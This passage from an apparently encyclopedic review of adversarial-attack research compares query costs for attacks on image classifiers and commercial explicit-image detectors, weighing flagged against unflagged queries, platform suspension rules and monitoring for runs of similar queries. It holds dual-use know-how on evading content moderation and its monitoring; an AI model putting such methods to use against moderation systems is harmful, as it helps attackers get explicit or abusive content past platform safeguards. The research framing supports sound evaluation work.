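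Counting only flagged queries could change how decision-based attacks rank against score-based ones. Score-based attacks usually start from the original image and stop at the first success, so the classifier flags every query except the last. Suppose a score-based attack makes 300 queries, of which 299 are flagged, and a decision-based attack makes 500, of which 250 are flagged. The score-based attack makes 200 fewer queries in total but 49 more that are flagged. However, Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that a security-critical filter would return scores.

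Training a surrogate also requires flagged queries if the attacker labels the training images with the target's replies, because the set must include images that the target flags. Debenedetti and colleagues did not measure how many this would take.

### Measuring cost at any ratio

The 2023 experiments mostly set $c_0=0$ and counted only flagged queries. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this treats unflagged queries as free, even when an attack makes millions of them. They give each unflagged query a cost of 1 and each flagged query a cost of $c^*$:

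$$\text{cost}=N_{\text{flagged}}\,c^*+N_{\text{unflagged}} .$$

Dividing the 2023 formula by $c_0$ gives the same expression, with $c^*=1+c_{\text{flagged}}/c_0$. Setting $c^*=1$ gives the ordinary query count. As $c^*$ grows, flagged queries come to dominate the total cost. OPT's cost relative to the Boundary Attack's falls from 2.14 at $c^*=1$ to 1.39 at $c^*=10$, but only to 1.30 at $c^*=1{,}000$.

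With this formula, a reader can find the ratio at which two attacks cost the same. Debenedetti and colleagues tested RayS and a variant meant to draw fewer flags on a commercial detector of explicit images. At a median l∞ distance of 32/255, RayS had used 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, while the variant had used 311, of which 79 were flagged. The costs are equal when

$$53+172\,c^*=232+79\,c^*,$$

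which gives $c^*\approx1.9$. The detector's operator charged the same for every query, so RayS was cheaper in money. On a platform where a flagged query costs more than about twice as much as an unflagged one, the variant would be cheaper.

Other comparisons have a much higher break-even point. On ImageNet under l2, one variant of HopSkipJump cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.56 but increased unflagged queries by a factor of about 1,400. Based on the medians in the table, the variant is cheaper than the original only if a flagged query costs more than roughly 3,300 unflagged ones.

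Debenedetti and colleagues use published rules to estimate that the true ratio is 1,000 to 10,000 for large social networks. X (formerly Twitter) allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after repeated violations, which they guess means five to ten. That gives 240 to 480 posts per violation if the violations all fall in one day, or about 1,000 to 1,900 if they are spread over four days, so X's rules support only the lower end of the estimate. The HopSkipJump variant's break-even point lies inside the estimated range, so the estimate doesn't show which version costs less.

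Counting every flagged query equally is also a simplification, because penalties increase in steps. Under the Meta rules that Debenedetti and colleagues cite, the seventh violation leads to a one-day restriction on posting and the tenth to a 30-day restriction.

Unflagged queries can use up more accounts than flagged ones if there are enough of them. Salmani and colleagues give the example of an attack on X with 100 flagged queries and a million unflagged ones. If ten violations lead to a suspension, the flagged queries use up ten accounts. The unflagged queries would fill the daily posting limit more than 400 times. Salmani and colleagues count each full limit as one more account, so the unflagged queries use up about 40 times as many accounts as the flagged ones. An attacker who waited for the limit to reset would instead need more than a year.

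Salmani and colleagues also compared attacks at equal total cost instead of equal query counts. The table shows median l2 distances on one ImageNet classifier for four unmodified decision-based attacks, including two not discussed so far, GeoDA and SurFree.

| Attack | $c^*=2$, total cost 10,000 | $c^*=1{,}000$, total cost 250,000 |
|---|---|---|
| CGBA | 1.21 | 9.97 |
| HopSkipJump | 2.24 | 23.72 |
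| GeoDA | 2.80 | 10.80 |
| SurFree | 4.09 | 17.49 |

HopSkipJump falls from second place to last when the cost ratio $c^*$ rises from 2 to 1,000 and the total cost budget rises from 10,000 to 250,000. The higher ratio may explain the drop, but HopSkipJump may also do badly in short runs. If half of an attack's queries are flagged, the first budget allows about 6,700 queries and the second only about 500.

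Adapting the attacks to the cost ratio made little difference at $c^*=2$, where HopSkipJump's median distance fell from 2.24 to 2.13, but at $c^*=1{,}000$ it fell from 23.72 to 12.28. An attack designed to minimise the number of queries can therefore have a much higher total cost than necessary when query costs are very unequal.

The true ratio varies between services and is hard to estimate, so Debenedetti and colleagues recommend that papers report both total and flagged queries so that readers can apply their own costs. Salmani and colleagues suggest extending the measure to services where each class has its own cost, which would require counting each class separately.

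### Monitoring for runs of similar queries

A service can also look for patterns across queries, since an attack sends many nearly identical images. *From Head to Tail* notes that a provider could easily detect such large-scale, similar requests and cut off the attack. The flagged-query formula does not account for this, because it depends only on how the classifier labels each image. Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge the omission, but they limited each attack to 1,000 flagged queries per image, reasoning that attacks needing more would probably not be viable against a service with any monitoring.

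A query count measured without monitoring can understate how difficult an attack would be against a monitored service, especially if the attack is long. If each query had a 0.1% chance of causing the service to block the attacker, an attack of 314 queries would finish without being blocked 73% of the time. The chance would fall to 17% for HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries and to 1% for the Boundary Attack's 4,555. Real monitoring would depend on how similar the queries are, so the risk would vary between queries and between attacks.

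In a test on a monitored service, the evaluator should count a blocked run as a failure that used the full query budget. The evaluator should also report how many runs the service blocked and after how many queries, because without these figures readers can't tell whether a low success rate reflects the classifier's robustness or the monitoring.
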